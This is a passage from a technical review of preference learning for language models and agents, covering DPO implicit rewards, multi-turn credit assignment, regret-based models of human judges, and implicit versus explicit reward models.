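The researchers attribute the decline with more beams to over-optimization, in which a search exploits errors in a learned score. The growing length is surprising at first, because each additional uncertain token lowers the probability of a text. One possible explanation is copying. In a sample from the paper, the summaries produced with 5 and 20 beams repeat long stretches of the post word for word. Once a model has begun to copy, it may be nearly certain of each next token, so the extra length lowers the probability only slightly.

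### Why implicit rewards fall during training

Developers who monitor DPO often see the implicit rewards of the preferred responses fall during training. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues explain why this is expected. Averaged over responses from the reference policy, the implicit reward is −β times a divergence between that policy and the trained model. This average starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the two differ. In the two-token example it is −0.45, although no answer has a negative true reward.

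Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO. This makes those responses typical of the reference policy, so their average score has to fall during DPO. When the researchers skipped this fine-tuning, the scores of preferred responses stayed above zero. A falling implicit reward therefore shows that probability has moved to other responses, not that the judges have a low opinion of the preferred ones.

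### When someone else decides what comes next

Both the cancellation and the training loss rely on deterministic dynamics. Text generation satisfies this condition while the model is writing alone. In a conversation of several turns, however, what comes next also depends on the user's replies, and for an agent that uses tools, it depends on the tools' results. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues name conversations and web-browsing agents as promising applications, and suggest that DPO on complete runs could teach an agent how to explore, but their proof doesn't cover these settings.

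Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out what is missing. Let an action be everything the model writes in one turn, followed by a reply from outside. For an optimal policy, the score of a turn is still an advantage:

β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] = r(s,a) + E[V(s')] − V(s)

But the sum over a complete run now leaves something behind:

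Σ r(s,a) = Σ β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + V(x) + Σ (V(s') − E[V(s')])

The last sum measures luck, since each term is how much better the reply was than the average reply the agent could expect. V(x) cancels when we compare two runs from the same prompt, but the luck doesn't, because each run has its own.

DPO can reverse a decision when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a service agent can send a standard answer worth 0.5 or refer the case to a specialist. A referral is worth 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1 on average. With β = 1 and a reference policy that chooses each option half the time, the optimal agent refers 62% of cases. A judge then compares referrals with standard answers. She almost always prefers a referral that worked, and she prefers a failed one 38% of the time, so she prefers referrals 44% of the time overall. DPO's score for a run depends only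 on what the agent did, so the agent that best fits her labels refers 44% of cases and usually sends the standard answer. The labels reflect how often she prefers referrals, and she prefers a run that is better by 9.5 hardly more often than one that is better by 3.

When only one of two referrals worked, the judge nearly always prefers that one. But the agent did the same thing in both, so their implicit rewards are equal, and DPO predicts a 50% chance that the judge prefers the one that worked.

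Xiong and colleagues exclude the tokens of outside messages, such as tool results and customer replies, from the loss. They mention earlier attempts that treated these messages as text the model had written. Training would then credit the model for a tool's good result or a customer's good mood.

In their own application, every luck term is zero because a program that the model writes for a math problem nearly always gives the same output when run again. Their multi-turn training raised a Gemma model with 7 billion parameters from 77.5% to 83.9% on a set of grade-school problems, and from 46.1% to 51.2% on a harder set. For conversations with a person or another language model, they warn that the same loss is biased and doesn't lead to the optimal policy. Correcting it would require training a value network, using it to estimate the luck in each run, and adjusting the comparison to match.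 This brings back much of the training that DPO was meant to remove, and they left it for future work. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) does use an explicit Q-function, defined in terms of preferences, and treats single-response text generation as the special case without chance.

In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to ordinary DPO, arguing that the normalizing number Z depends on the state and so can't cancel over several turns. This is true of their starting formula, which has the immediate reward in the exponent, as if each turn were the last. If the exponent has the Q-value instead, the state terms cancel whenever the environment is deterministic.

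DMPO penalizes changes in how often the agent visits each state-action pair. The constant Z is then the same for all states, and normalizing for length removes it even when two runs have different numbers of turns. The resulting loss gives earlier turns more weight. With γ = 0.9 and three turns, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30.

Under this derivation, the implied reward of a turn is, up to a constant, β times the sum of the log-ratios of all turns so far, rather than that turn's log-ratio alone. The same trained model therefore has two different implicit rewards, depending on which penalty one assumes. DMPO doesn't remove the effect of luck either, because its ideal pattern of visits may require favorable replies to become more common, which no policy can bring about. Shi and colleagues concede that in general no loss function can rigorously optimize the objective in such environments, and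 present theirs as a good approximation.

Much of the newer work on agents doesn't address the problem. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* that they neglect randomness in the environment. They give more weight to turns where the reference model was less confident, so their weights don't measure what a turn was worth. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) applies DPO to whole runs of a tool-using agent and calls the resulting supervision coarse. The survey *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026) lists as an open problem what one can determine about a single turn's probability ratio when the user's behavior is unknown.

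Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, compares single decisions instead of whole runs by building each preference pair at the point where two runs diverge. Both options in a pair start from the same state, so that state's value cancels when DPO compares them. With 161 such pairs, DPO raised an agent's average reward on 375 simulated customer-service tasks from 0.338 to 0.355, with most of the gain in the airline and retail tasks.

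*Davinci-Tool* (2026) uses 1,150 pairs of this kind. Only the two diverging turns enter the loss, but the labels come from the outcomes of the complete runs. The loss is the same as in the first derivation, except that one turn replaces the whole response. But the Q-value no longer equals the reward, because the episode continues after the turn. For example, a turn that looks up a booking may be preferred because a refund went through five steps later, so the quantity that DPO fits as the lookup's "reward" is closer to its Q-value. The estimate is also noisy if each option has only one continuation.

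The same substitution occurs outside DPO. Xiong and colleagues note that developers often label a step of a mathematical solution by generating many continuations from it and recording how many reach the right answer. Developers call a model trained on these labels a process reward model, but Xiong and colleagues point out that building one is essentially a way of learning Q-values.

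## What is learned when people judge decisions and not only outcomes?

In robotics and games, the two segments in a preference pair usually stop before the task is finished, so the judge must decide whether to count what would probably happen next. If she does, her labels reflect the value of future states, and a "reward" fitted to those labels will include that value too.

### Two models of a comparison

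Most methods assume that a judge compares partial returns, the sums of the rewards inside each segment. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

P(first preferred) = σ(Σ r over the first segment − Σ r over the second)

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead compare how good the decisions were. The regret of an action is its advantage with the sign reversed, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its actions:

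regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s,a)] = −Σ A(s,a)

P(first preferred) = σ(regret of the second − regret of the first)

Here V and Q are the ordinary optimal ones, with no bonus for randomness, and there is no discounting.

The later paper by Knox and colleagues on mistaking advantages for rewards gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. One segment takes two steps toward the goal and the other takes two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the first model predicts that the judge is equally likely to choose either. Each step away wastes one move and requires another to undo it, for a regret of 2. The segment that moves away therefore has a regret of 4 and the other has a regret of 0, so the second model predicts that the judge will choose the better segment 98% of the time.

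When each action leads to one definite next state, the regret of an action is V(s) − r(s,a) − V(s'). The intermediate values cancel along the segment, which leaves

−regret = Σ r + V(where the segment stops) − V(where it starts)

If both segments start five steps from the goal, the one that moves away scores −2 − 7 + 5 = −4 and the one that moves closer scores −2 − 3 + 5 = 0. A program that assumes the judge compares partial returns can fit such a judge's preferences perfectly by giving each action a "reward" of r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s), which is the action's advantage.

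The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end state and involve no chance. Complete responses to the same prompt meet all three conditions.

In the house with the key and the chest, holding the key is worth 4 and standing at the drawer is worth 3 if we leave out the randomness bonus. Single steps then have these scores:

| Step | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
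| Start: take the key | −1 | 0 |
| Start: leave | 0 | 3 |
| Key held: open the chest | 4 | 0 |
| Key held: leave | 0 | 4 |

Suppose the woman judges clips of these steps herself. If she judges by partial return, she prefers leaving to taking the key 73% of the time, and nearly always prefers opening the chest to taking the key. If she judges by regret, she prefers taking the key to leaving 95% of the time and is indifferent between taking the key and opening the chest. Only the first set of labels shows that she wants the contents of the chest and dislikes fetching the key.

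More regret labels would not distinguish rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping, because those rewards have the same advantages and so produce the same labels. If the labels instead followed partial return with Bradley-Terry noise, enough comparisons of single steps would determine every reward up to one shared constant.

Knox and colleagues nevertheless prove that, with unlimited data, regret labels always identify the optimal policies, whereas partial-return labels sometimes do not. In one of their examples, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability. A judge who compares partial returns without error ranks winning above the safe option and losing below it. She would give the same ranking if the prize were 9, although the gamble would then be worth less on average than the safe option. A judge who goes by regret prefers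 the gamble when the prize is 11 and the safe option when it is 9, whether or not the gamble happened to win. Regret judgments are thus the better guide to how to act in a given environment, while partial-return judgments are the better guide to what the judge wants for its own sake, provided their noise shows how strong each preference is.

### How people judged a delivery game

To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 and hitting a sheep lost 50, and either ended the episode. Each move lost 1 or 2 depending on the road, coins earned a small reward, and roadblocks carried a small penalty. The instructions gave these amounts as money. After practicing, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of short segments.

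Of 143 participants, the researchers excluded 58 who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 preferences. The researchers measured each model's average loss on preferences held out from fitting, where a lower loss means that the model gave the actual answers a higher probability:

| Model | Loss |
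|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Partial return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
| Three freely fitted weights | 0.548 |

The last model puts separate weights on the value of the starting state, the partial return and the value of the end state. Judging by partial return would give weights of 0, 1 and 0, and judging by regret would give −1, 1 and 1. The fitted weights, scaled so that the largest is 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. The participants gave the value of the end state almost as much weight as the rewards along the way, but corrected for the value of the starting state only about half as much as regret would.

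This is good evidence that people look ahead, at least in a game like this one. The size of the gap between the models is less informative, because the researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which the models disagreed. The participants also knew the rewards and had a clear destination, and the game involved no chance. Even the best model predicted individual answers only modestly better than a coin toss.

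Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used the same kind of game to test whether people can change how they judge. Some participants saw each segment's partial return or regret on the screen. Others learned to calculate one of these quantities. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, asking which path had better immediate outcomes, or which reflected better decision-making, instead of "Which path do you prefer?"

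| Intervention | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the quantity | Significant | Significant |
| Teach people to calculate it | Significant | Significant |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Significant | None |
| Change the question | Small but significant | Slight, not significant |

The first intervention had about 40 people per group, and the others had only 9 or 10. Participants who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a new game reported more trouble concentrating, which may explain why the training did not carry over. They also had less room to improve, because in the new game untrained people already fitted the regret model better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial-return model.

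Another version added chance, with tunnels that took the van to random places. Here a third model differs from regret. It adds the change in value from start to finish to the partial return, so it counts good and bad luck. A question designed to move people toward this model ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") moved them significantly toward regret instead.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) offers weaker evidence from robotics. Five volunteers compared segments and could see the total reward of each. In one type of comparison, most preferred the segment with the lower total, because a high-scoring segment can still look clumsy or indirect. This might reflect regret, but engineers designed the rewards, which did not necessarily match what the volunteers valued. The volunteers may simply have preferred smooth movement.

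Such findings have changed how some researchers simulate judges. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories by total reward but avoids comparing short segments this way, because partial-return labels don't match human judgments. However, a label for a whole trajectory gives less information about which step mattered.

### A fitted advantage in the place of a reward

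In their later paper, Knox and colleagues examined what standard reward learning produces when people judge by regret. The method fits a score g(s,a) so that the difference between two segments' total scores predicts the preference label. The procedure is the same however people judge, but g approximates the reward when the labels reflect partial return and the optimal advantage when they reflect regret.

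An engineer can choose the action with the highest g in each state, or treat g as a reward and run reinforcement learning. If g is the exact advantage, both uses give optimal behavior in the original environment because the value terms cancel. If g is an estimate, its highest value may not be exactly zero in every state, and then the two uses can give different behavior.

One source of error is a constant that the labels leave open. Adding the same number to every score has no effect on comparisons between segments of equal length. Suppose again that the woman can put the key back in the drawer for a reward of 0. These three sets of scores fit all such comparisons equally well:

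| Step | Exact advantage | Every score 1 higher | Every score 4 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Leave at the start | −3 | −2 | −7 |
| Open the chest | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| Leave with the key | −4 | −3 | −8 |
| Put the key back | −1 | 0 | −5 |

An agent that picks the highest score in each state takes the key and opens the chest in all three cases. With the higher scores, an agent that maximizes the sum of scores gains 1 each time it takes the key and puts it back, so it never opens the chest. With the lower scores, it leaves at once, because leaving totals −7 while taking the key and opening the chest totals −8.

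### Loops and the end of the episode

Knox and colleagues derived a general rule for tasks without chance or discounting. It depends on the highest total score of any loop, meaning a segment that starts and ends in the same state. If that total is positive, the agent can raise its score without limit by repeating the loop, so it will never finish the episode. If it is negative, the agent will finish, because its score would fall without limit if it went on forever. Either behavior may suit the task, since a delivery should end but a robot that gains reward at every step should keep going.

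They tested the rule in 90 small gridworlds. In a third of these, the best behavior was never to finish. Across 1,080 runs, simulated judges who went by regret supplied 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences over segments of one or two steps, with or without noise. The two ways of using the scores performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In 73 of the other 75, the rule correctly predicted from the best loop which way would do better. In the remaining 2, both agents were close to optimal.

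The researchers found the rule by analyzing 90 small gridworlds, apparently the same ones, so the 73 out of 75 does not independently confirm it. The argument about loops does not depend on the experiment, but the experiment shows that this problem accounted for nearly all the differences in these worlds. The rule is of limited use for preventing the problem, because nobody has worked out what makes the best loop's total positive or negative in a given case.

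A partial remedy is to add idle steps after the episode ends, which stay in the end state and have a score fixed at zero. People can then compare a segment of one move and two idle steps with a segment of three moves. If a constant is added to the score of every real move, the first total includes it once and the second includes it three times, so the labels give information about the constant.

In 30 gridworlds, this brought the best score in each state closer to zero and greatly improved the performance of agents that used the scores as rewards. It made no noticeable difference to agents that chose the highest score. The best scores still weren't exactly zero, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the episode often remains. They also considered subtracting the best score in each state from every score in that state. This removes the problem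 completely if the judge goes by regret, but they advise against it because it can change which policy is best if she goes by partial return.

The same issue had a large effect on results from the human data in the delivery game. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1, standard reward learning scored −12.7 without the segments that ended early, while the regret model scored 0.999. After the researchers added such segments, both methods reached near-optimal driving with enough data, though the regret model did so more often with little data. The standard method may have benefited from its simple reward, a weighted sum of six features of a move, which has limited ability to represent the value of particular places on the map.

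These simulations also assume that judges correct fully for the starting position, but the people in the delivery game made about half the correction. A judge of single steps with the fitted weights would score taking the key at −1 + 0.94 × 4 − 0.53 × 3 = 1.17 and putting it back at 0 + 0.94 × 3 − 0.53 × 4 = 0.70. The round trip totals 1.87, so an agent with these scores as rewards would carry the key back and forth forever. Idle steps don't help here, because the error comes from how she judges, not from an undetermined constant.

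Knox and colleagues found that mistaking an advantage for a reward did less harm than one might expect. Learning was faster with even estimated advantages than with the true reward, though exact advantages made it faster still. They suggest this may explain why methods based on partial return work so well even though they poorly describe how people judge.

### What a chat assistant's reward model may contain

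Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to the reward models behind ChatGPT, Sparrow and Llama 2. These models score single responses, and developers train the language model on the scores as if the conversation ended after each response, which in reinforcement learning terms means setting the discount factor γ to zero.

The training code is the same whether the score is interpreted as a reward or an advantage. If it is a reward, though, setting the discount γ to zero is hard to justify for an assistant that holds conversations of several turns. The preference data can't be used to choose a better discount, because a segment of one action has the same partial return whatever γ is. If the score is an advantage, the response with the highest score is the best one to give at any discount, because the advantage already includes the value of later turns.

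Suppose a user asks which of two medicines to take. One response guesses, and another asks about allergies. A rater may give the question a higher score because it will lead to a better answer, even though the question alone doesn't help the user. Someone who reads the score as a reward would conclude that the rater likes being asked questions. The score is still useful for choosing a response at that point in the conversation. But it would be a poor guide if the user's medical history were already available, unless the reward model had learned when questions help.

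*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that people judge a partial solution by imagining how it will probably continue, and that their preference may reverse if they expect it to go badly. Their judgment then includes the value of the continuation they expect, which may not be the optimal one that the regret model assumes.

How far this applies to actual raters is uncertain. The evidence for regret comes mainly from grid games, where people can see the destination. A rater who reads one response may not think about later turns, and if the conversation ends after that response, the two models coincide. The argument also treats a whole response as one action. Knox and colleagues take no position on whether developers should train the model token by token.

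Reinterpreting these scores as advantages is not enough for developers who want to plan over whole conversations. If they add up the scores over several turns, the undetermined constant becomes a problem again and could make an assistant prolong a conversation or cut it short. To learn an actual reward from regret-based labels, they would have to estimate the optimal advantage for each candidate reward during training. Knox and colleagues consider this an open research problem for tasks as complex as dialogue.

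### Fitting the advantage on purpose

Hejna, Rafailov and Sikchi (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, accept that people judge by regret and give up on learning a reward. Their method uses the relation between a softmax agent's choices and its advantages, A(s,a) = β log π(a|s). Putting this into the regret model, without discounting, gives

P(first preferred) = σ(Σ β log π(a|s) over the first segment − Σ β log π(a|s) over the second)

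The program adjusts the policy π until these probabilities fit the labels. The formula resembles the one for DPO, with segments in place of complete responses and no reference policy. The two segments don't have to start in the same state or run to the end state, and the formula applies to any decision process, including those with random transitions.

This also removes the undetermined constant. The probabilities of the actions in a state must sum to one, so adding 1 to every log-probability would make the policy invalid. Hejna and colleagues then use the policy directly, without a second stage of reinforcement learning in which an agent could find a loop that accumulates reward.

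The method depends on the judge more than standard reward learning does, because it cannot interpret labels based on partial return. If the woman told it honestly that she disliked fetching keys, it would learn a policy that tends to leave without one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* reports a similar result from simulations, where learning with the regret model from partial-return labels did worse than learning with the partial-return model from regret labels.

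### When the judge's forecast is wrong

Explaining people's judgments by regret requires assuming that they can recognize optimal behavior. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, point out that people often want help from AI because they can't. In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure to its right and mistakenly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. She therefore prefers a segment in which the robot moves left. A program that has the correct map and interprets her choice as if she had it too will infer that she wants something at the left edge.

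*SP3O* (2026) also objects that the regret model requires evaluators to know or estimate the advantage function, and proposes a model between partial return and regret that requires less knowledge. Marklund and Van Roy instead use the *bootstrapped return*, which is the partial return plus the judge's estimate V of future return, which may be wrong. Unlike regret, it does not correct for the starting position.

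*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that standard reward learning can recover the value function V instead of the reward when the judge considers both the rewards earned and the value of the state reached. In the proof, the reward depends only on the state, and the judge compares pairs of single steps that begin in the same state. Both steps therefore earn the same reward, so only the values of the two states reached affect her choice. With unlimited data that link all the states, the fitted "reward" equals V plus a constant. The authors expect longer segments to give a mixture of reward and value.

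This error is worse than mistaking an advantage for a reward, because a reward that depends only on the state reached cannot subtract the value of the state left behind. Marklund and colleagues show the consequences in a world with three states. The reward is 0 in an ordinary state, −1 in a stepping stone, and large in a goal. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the ordinary state. Getting from the ordinary state to the stepping stone usually takes many attempts. From the stepping stone, the agent can move to the goal or stay.

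Suppose each attempt succeeds one time in ten and the goal is worth 20. An agent that always heads for the goal spends on average ten steps in the ordinary state, one on the stepping stone and one at the goal, for an average reward of 19/12, or about 1.6 per step. If we set the value of the ordinary state to zero, the values are:

| State | True reward | Value, and so fitted "reward" |
|---|---|---|
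| Ordinary state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 15.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.4 |

With the fitted rewards, staying on the stepping stone gives 15.8 per step, while going around through the goal averages 2.9. So the agent stays, even though the judge was right about everything, including the stepping stone's value. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest average possible in this world.

Better forecasts would therefore not prevent this error, but bad forecasts can also cause harm. *RLHS* (2025) tries to correct them by showing evaluators the simulated consequences of an AI consultant's advice before they rate it. Training on these ratings served users better than training on immediate feedback, both in three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, and satisfaction remained high. Raters who see an outcome have less need to guess it, but their ratings still combine how good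 the advice was in itself with how good its consequences were. The paper also cautions that a simple simulation may not capture the consequences of advice in long, multi-stage processes.

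## How well do implicit rewards work when they score or train language models?

Developers use implicit rewards to pick the best of several finished responses, or to train a language model further by reinforcement learning. The reported results include both gains and failures. A failure may come from mistaking an advantage for a reward, but it may also come from a poor estimate of the score or from training the new model without the randomness bonus that the score assumes.

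### Training on an imitator's scores

*Beyond Imitation* tests its score with a method called Dense-Path REINFORCE. The researchers fine-tuned four base models on 100,000 example responses, then had each model write new responses to the same prompts. They scored every token by its log-probability relative to the checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. REINFORCE then made a token more likely if the scores from that token to the end of the response added up to a high total.

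GPT-4o compared the new responses with those of the fine-tuned model and counted ties as half a win. The win rates below are for three sets of prompts, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA, in that order:

| Base model | Full method | Log-probabilities without the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6%, 62.5%, 62.7% | 49.8%, 46.4%, 46.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3%, 55.2%, 59.8% | 46.6%, 44.9%, 45.7% |
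| Mistral-7B | 61.0%, 60.7%, 59.3% | 44.5%, 40.3%, 42.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7%, 58.9%, 66.8% | 50.6%, 48.1%, 48.8% |

The full method raised scores by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a fourth benchmark, MT-Bench, which grades answers from 1 to 10. Using log-probabilities alone lowered scores for all four models.

The checkpoint offsets the bias of log-probabilities toward short responses. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives a token a probability of 50% and the checkpoint gives it 45%. The token's log-probability is −0.69, which penalizes the model for writing it, but its score relative to the checkpoint is +0.11. The failure without the checkpoint is an example of mistaking an advantage for a reward, because the researchers used a soft advantage as the reward without its randomness bonus.

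The score that uses the checkpoint has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, with the checkpoint as the reference policy. The fine-tuned model would already be optimal for this score if training included a matching penalty for departing from the checkpoint. The researchers used only a tiny penalty, so training pushed the model further in the direction it had moved during the second half of fine-tuning. This can improve responses whether or not the score measures what the demonstrators wanted. Two other methods that use the same demonstrations but not this score also beat the fine-tuned model, with win rates of 51% to 61%.

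The study also compared the full method with a variant that credited every token with the response's total score, including the scores of earlier tokens. The variant did worse on all four models and all four benchmarks, though often by only a point or two. The gap was large for Mistral, whose win rate on AlpacaEval was 46.6% instead of 61.0%. A token cannot affect the scores of earlier tokens, so leaving those scores out of its credit removes noise without changing the average direction of training.

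Putting the network's own values back into the score lowered win rates by 2 to 9 points. Because these values cancel over a complete response, the drop more likely comes from noisier learning than from a change in which response is best. Win rates were also highest without discounting, which is when the values cancel exactly.

The paper offers a guarantee that raising the score will raise the true reward. The guaranteed gain in reward is the gain in score minus twice the response's length in tokens times the largest error for any token, where the error is the difference between the token's score and its reward. For a response of 1,024 tokens, the longest allowed in the study, a largest error of 0.01 subtracts about 20. An exact advantage can differ from the reward by much more than 0.01, as the woman's advantage for taking the key did, so the guarantee is of little use when the scores are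 advantages.

### When likely text becomes the goal

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, also trained models on the log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model, but with better results. They then tested a corrected score:

| Model and test | After fine-tuning | Trained on log-probabilities | Trained on corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Math, average of six mathematics tests | 44.1 | 48.9 | 50.2 |
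| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, same tests | 30.9 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, very long texts | 83.1 | 84.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, continuing stories | 85.8 | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| DeepWriter-8B, literature and arts | 70.6 | 69.6 | 74.2 |

Training with log-probabilities probably helped in mathematics because it makes a model concentrate on its most likely answers. If a model always makes the same mistake when it gets a problem wrong, this training makes it right every time on a problem it used to solve 60% of the time, but wrong every time on one it used to solve 40% of the time. The higher averages suggest that the most likely answer was usually right.

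Writing rarely has one right answer, and Wang and colleagues found that as training on log-probabilities went on, the entropy of the model's choices fell and its texts became more formulaic. They call this "triviality bias". They prove that, without regularization, the best policy for a single token is always to choose the most likely one. The same thing happens in the example of the man and his walks without the randomness bonus. The researchers did penalize departures from a reference policy, but with a weight of only 0.001.

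Likelihood also predicted quality poorly. When three language models picked out the best sentences in 10,000 texts, those sentences averaged a log-probability of −1.11 per token, compared with −1.08 for the rest.

Plain log-probabilities hurt in *Beyond Imitation* but often helped here, likely in part because Wang and colleagues averaged the scores over a response instead of adding them up. Suppose ten tokens score −1 each and the model adds ten nearly certain ones that score −0.01 each. The total falls from −10 to −10.1, which favors stopping early, but the average rises from −1 to about −0.5, which favors predictable padding. In the sample texts, training on average log-probabilities sometimes made the writing longer and more repetitive.

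The corrected score of a token is

log π_s + 3(1 − π_s)² log(π_s/π_b)

Here π_s is the token's probability under the fine-tuned model, and π_b is its probability under the same model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 10% to 50%, the correction changes its score from −0.69 to +0.51. If fine-tuning raised the probability from 90% to 99%, the score stays at about −0.01. The corrected score favors tokens that are typical of the fine-tuned model but not already nearly certain.

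This correction depends on the chosen token and doesn't cancel over a response, so it isn't potential-based shaping. It is meant to change which text is best, so its success doesn't show that the original log-probabilities were a good reward for writing. The correction alone did worse than the fine-tuned model on all nine writing measures. It compares against the model before any fine-tuning, whereas *Beyond Imitation* got its best results by comparing against a checkpoint from about halfway through.

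### Why DPO models misjudge paraphrases

Using a DPO model to rank complete responses to the same prompt does not involve mistaking Q-values or advantages for rewards, because the value of the prompt cancels when the responses are compared. Any errors in the ranking therefore have another cause.

Earlier comparisons, including one by Lin and colleagues in 2024, found that implicit reward models tend to generalize worse than explicit ones, which use a small extra layer to turn the network's internal representation of a response into a number. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared the two kinds by training both from the same language models, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss.

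Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model doesn't have to learn to write good responses in order to recognize them. This refutes one proposed explanation, that its job is harder because it must learn both. The model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin δ, while its chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β and the reference policy is right once in a million attempts, the trained model need not be right more than about 2.7 times in a million.

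An experiment confirmed this with a puzzle in which the solver must find a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. On new graphs, the implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model. The implicit model never produced a correct route itself.

Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on exact wording. Suppose training makes a model more likely to start its answer with "Yes". The probabilities of all first words must sum to one, so other likely first words, such as "Sure", lose some probability. An answer that starts with "Sure" can therefore lose reward even if it means the same thing. An explicit reward model can avoid this if its network represents the two answers similarly. For a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed representations,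 Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model does no better than chance on tokens it never saw in training.

They then trained both kinds of model to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement to four that disagreed. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, so they almost always preferred the responses that disagreed.

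The differences were smaller with ordinary preference data. The table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data and test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| General chat: similar responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat: paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat: mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics: similar responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
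| Mathematics: other mathematics responses | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics: chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit models did much better than explicit ones when trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, so they don't generalize worse in every respect. Razin and colleagues don't explain that advantage. They ruled out two other explanations for implicit models' weaknesses, because the gap remained when explicit models also used the representations of partial responses, and when implicit models didn't use a reference policy.

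These experiments rank whole responses, but single-token scores come from the same probabilities. A low token score may therefore mean only that the wording is unusual, whereas a low exact advantage would mean that the token made a good response less likely.

### Giving credit to single steps

A correct answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show which steps were good. Developers therefore use process reward models to score each step, but they disagree about what a step's "reward" is. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) deliberately chose the advantage in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, which describes earlier work that used the step's correctness and other work that used its Q-value.

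An advantage is useful here because it assigns credit where the chance of success changed. Suppose a model starts with a 50% chance of solving a problem and ends with a wrong answer:

| Step | Chance of success afterward | Credit from the outcome alone | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the equation | 60% | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Makes a sign error | 20% | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Simplifies correctly | 20% | −0.5 | 0 |
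| Gives a wrong answer | 0% | −0.5 | −0.2 |

Training on the outcome alone penalizes every step equally, so it would take many attempts to identify the steps at fault. The advantages put most of the penalty on the sign error. They sum to −0.5, the outcome minus the initial chance of success, so they leave the ranking of complete solutions unchanged. Setting up the equation gets positive credit because it helps, even though nobody has to value equations for their own sake. Q-values would work less well, because once a model had a 95% chance of success, it could receive 0.95 for every needless step it added.

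Yuan and colleagues estimate the advantages without step labels. They train a language model so that β log(π/π_ref) predicts whether a complete solution is correct, and score each step by its share of that log-ratio. The sum of the scores up to any step is the soft Q-value when the reward is the model's own total score for the complete solution and the reference policy writes the remaining steps.

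This last fact holds for any two language models, because the probabilities of all possible continuations sum to one, so it doesn't show that the score detects good steps. The same rule prevents the score from reflecting the value of the prompt. If every solution to an easy problem is correct, every solution should score high, but they can't all score above zero, since the trained model would then have to make all of them more likely than the reference policy does.

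Yuan and colleagues tested the scores by using them to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three language models. They judged each solution by its lowest-scoring step. This makes sense for advantages because it selects the solution whose worst mistake is mildest. The version trained with DPO chose a correct solution 50.4% of the time on average. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd, a method that labels steps by sampling many continuations, did so 47.8% of the time and needed about 39 times as much computation as the implicit version that used the least. Additional training on step labels didn't help.

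It is unclear how much of this success comes from good advantage estimates. A single solution was correct 39.1% of the time on average. Choosing solutions by the log-probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone raised this to 45.8%, more than half of the total gain. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was the model that training started from, and it had already been through preference training. Removing the reference policy from the trained model's score also made little difference, although the score is then a different quantity.

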